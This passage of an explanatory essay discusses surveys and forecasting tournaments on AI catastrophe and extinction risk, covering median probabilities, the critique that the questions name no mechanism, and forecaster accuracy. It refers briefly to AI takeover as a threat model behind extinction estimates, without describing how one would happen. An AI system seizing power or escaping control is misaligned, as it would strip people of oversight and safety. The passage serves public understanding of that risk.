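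The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. So the first major AI disaster may look more like an industrial accident than the start of a takeover.

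None of the questions in the table specifies how people would die or lose power. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism." Grace replied that researchers' views on the subject are worth knowing. Leaving out the mechanism avoids a vivid story that might have inflated the answers. But it also means that two people who both answered 5% could be relying on different arguments, and new evidence against takeover might change only one of their answers.

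Someone can give a low estimate and still be concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes another survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a view that someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction could easily share.

The forecasters' accuracy so far is little help in choosing between their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 tournament's predictions on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. That is a reason to take both groups seriously, but forecasting events three years away is very different from estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.
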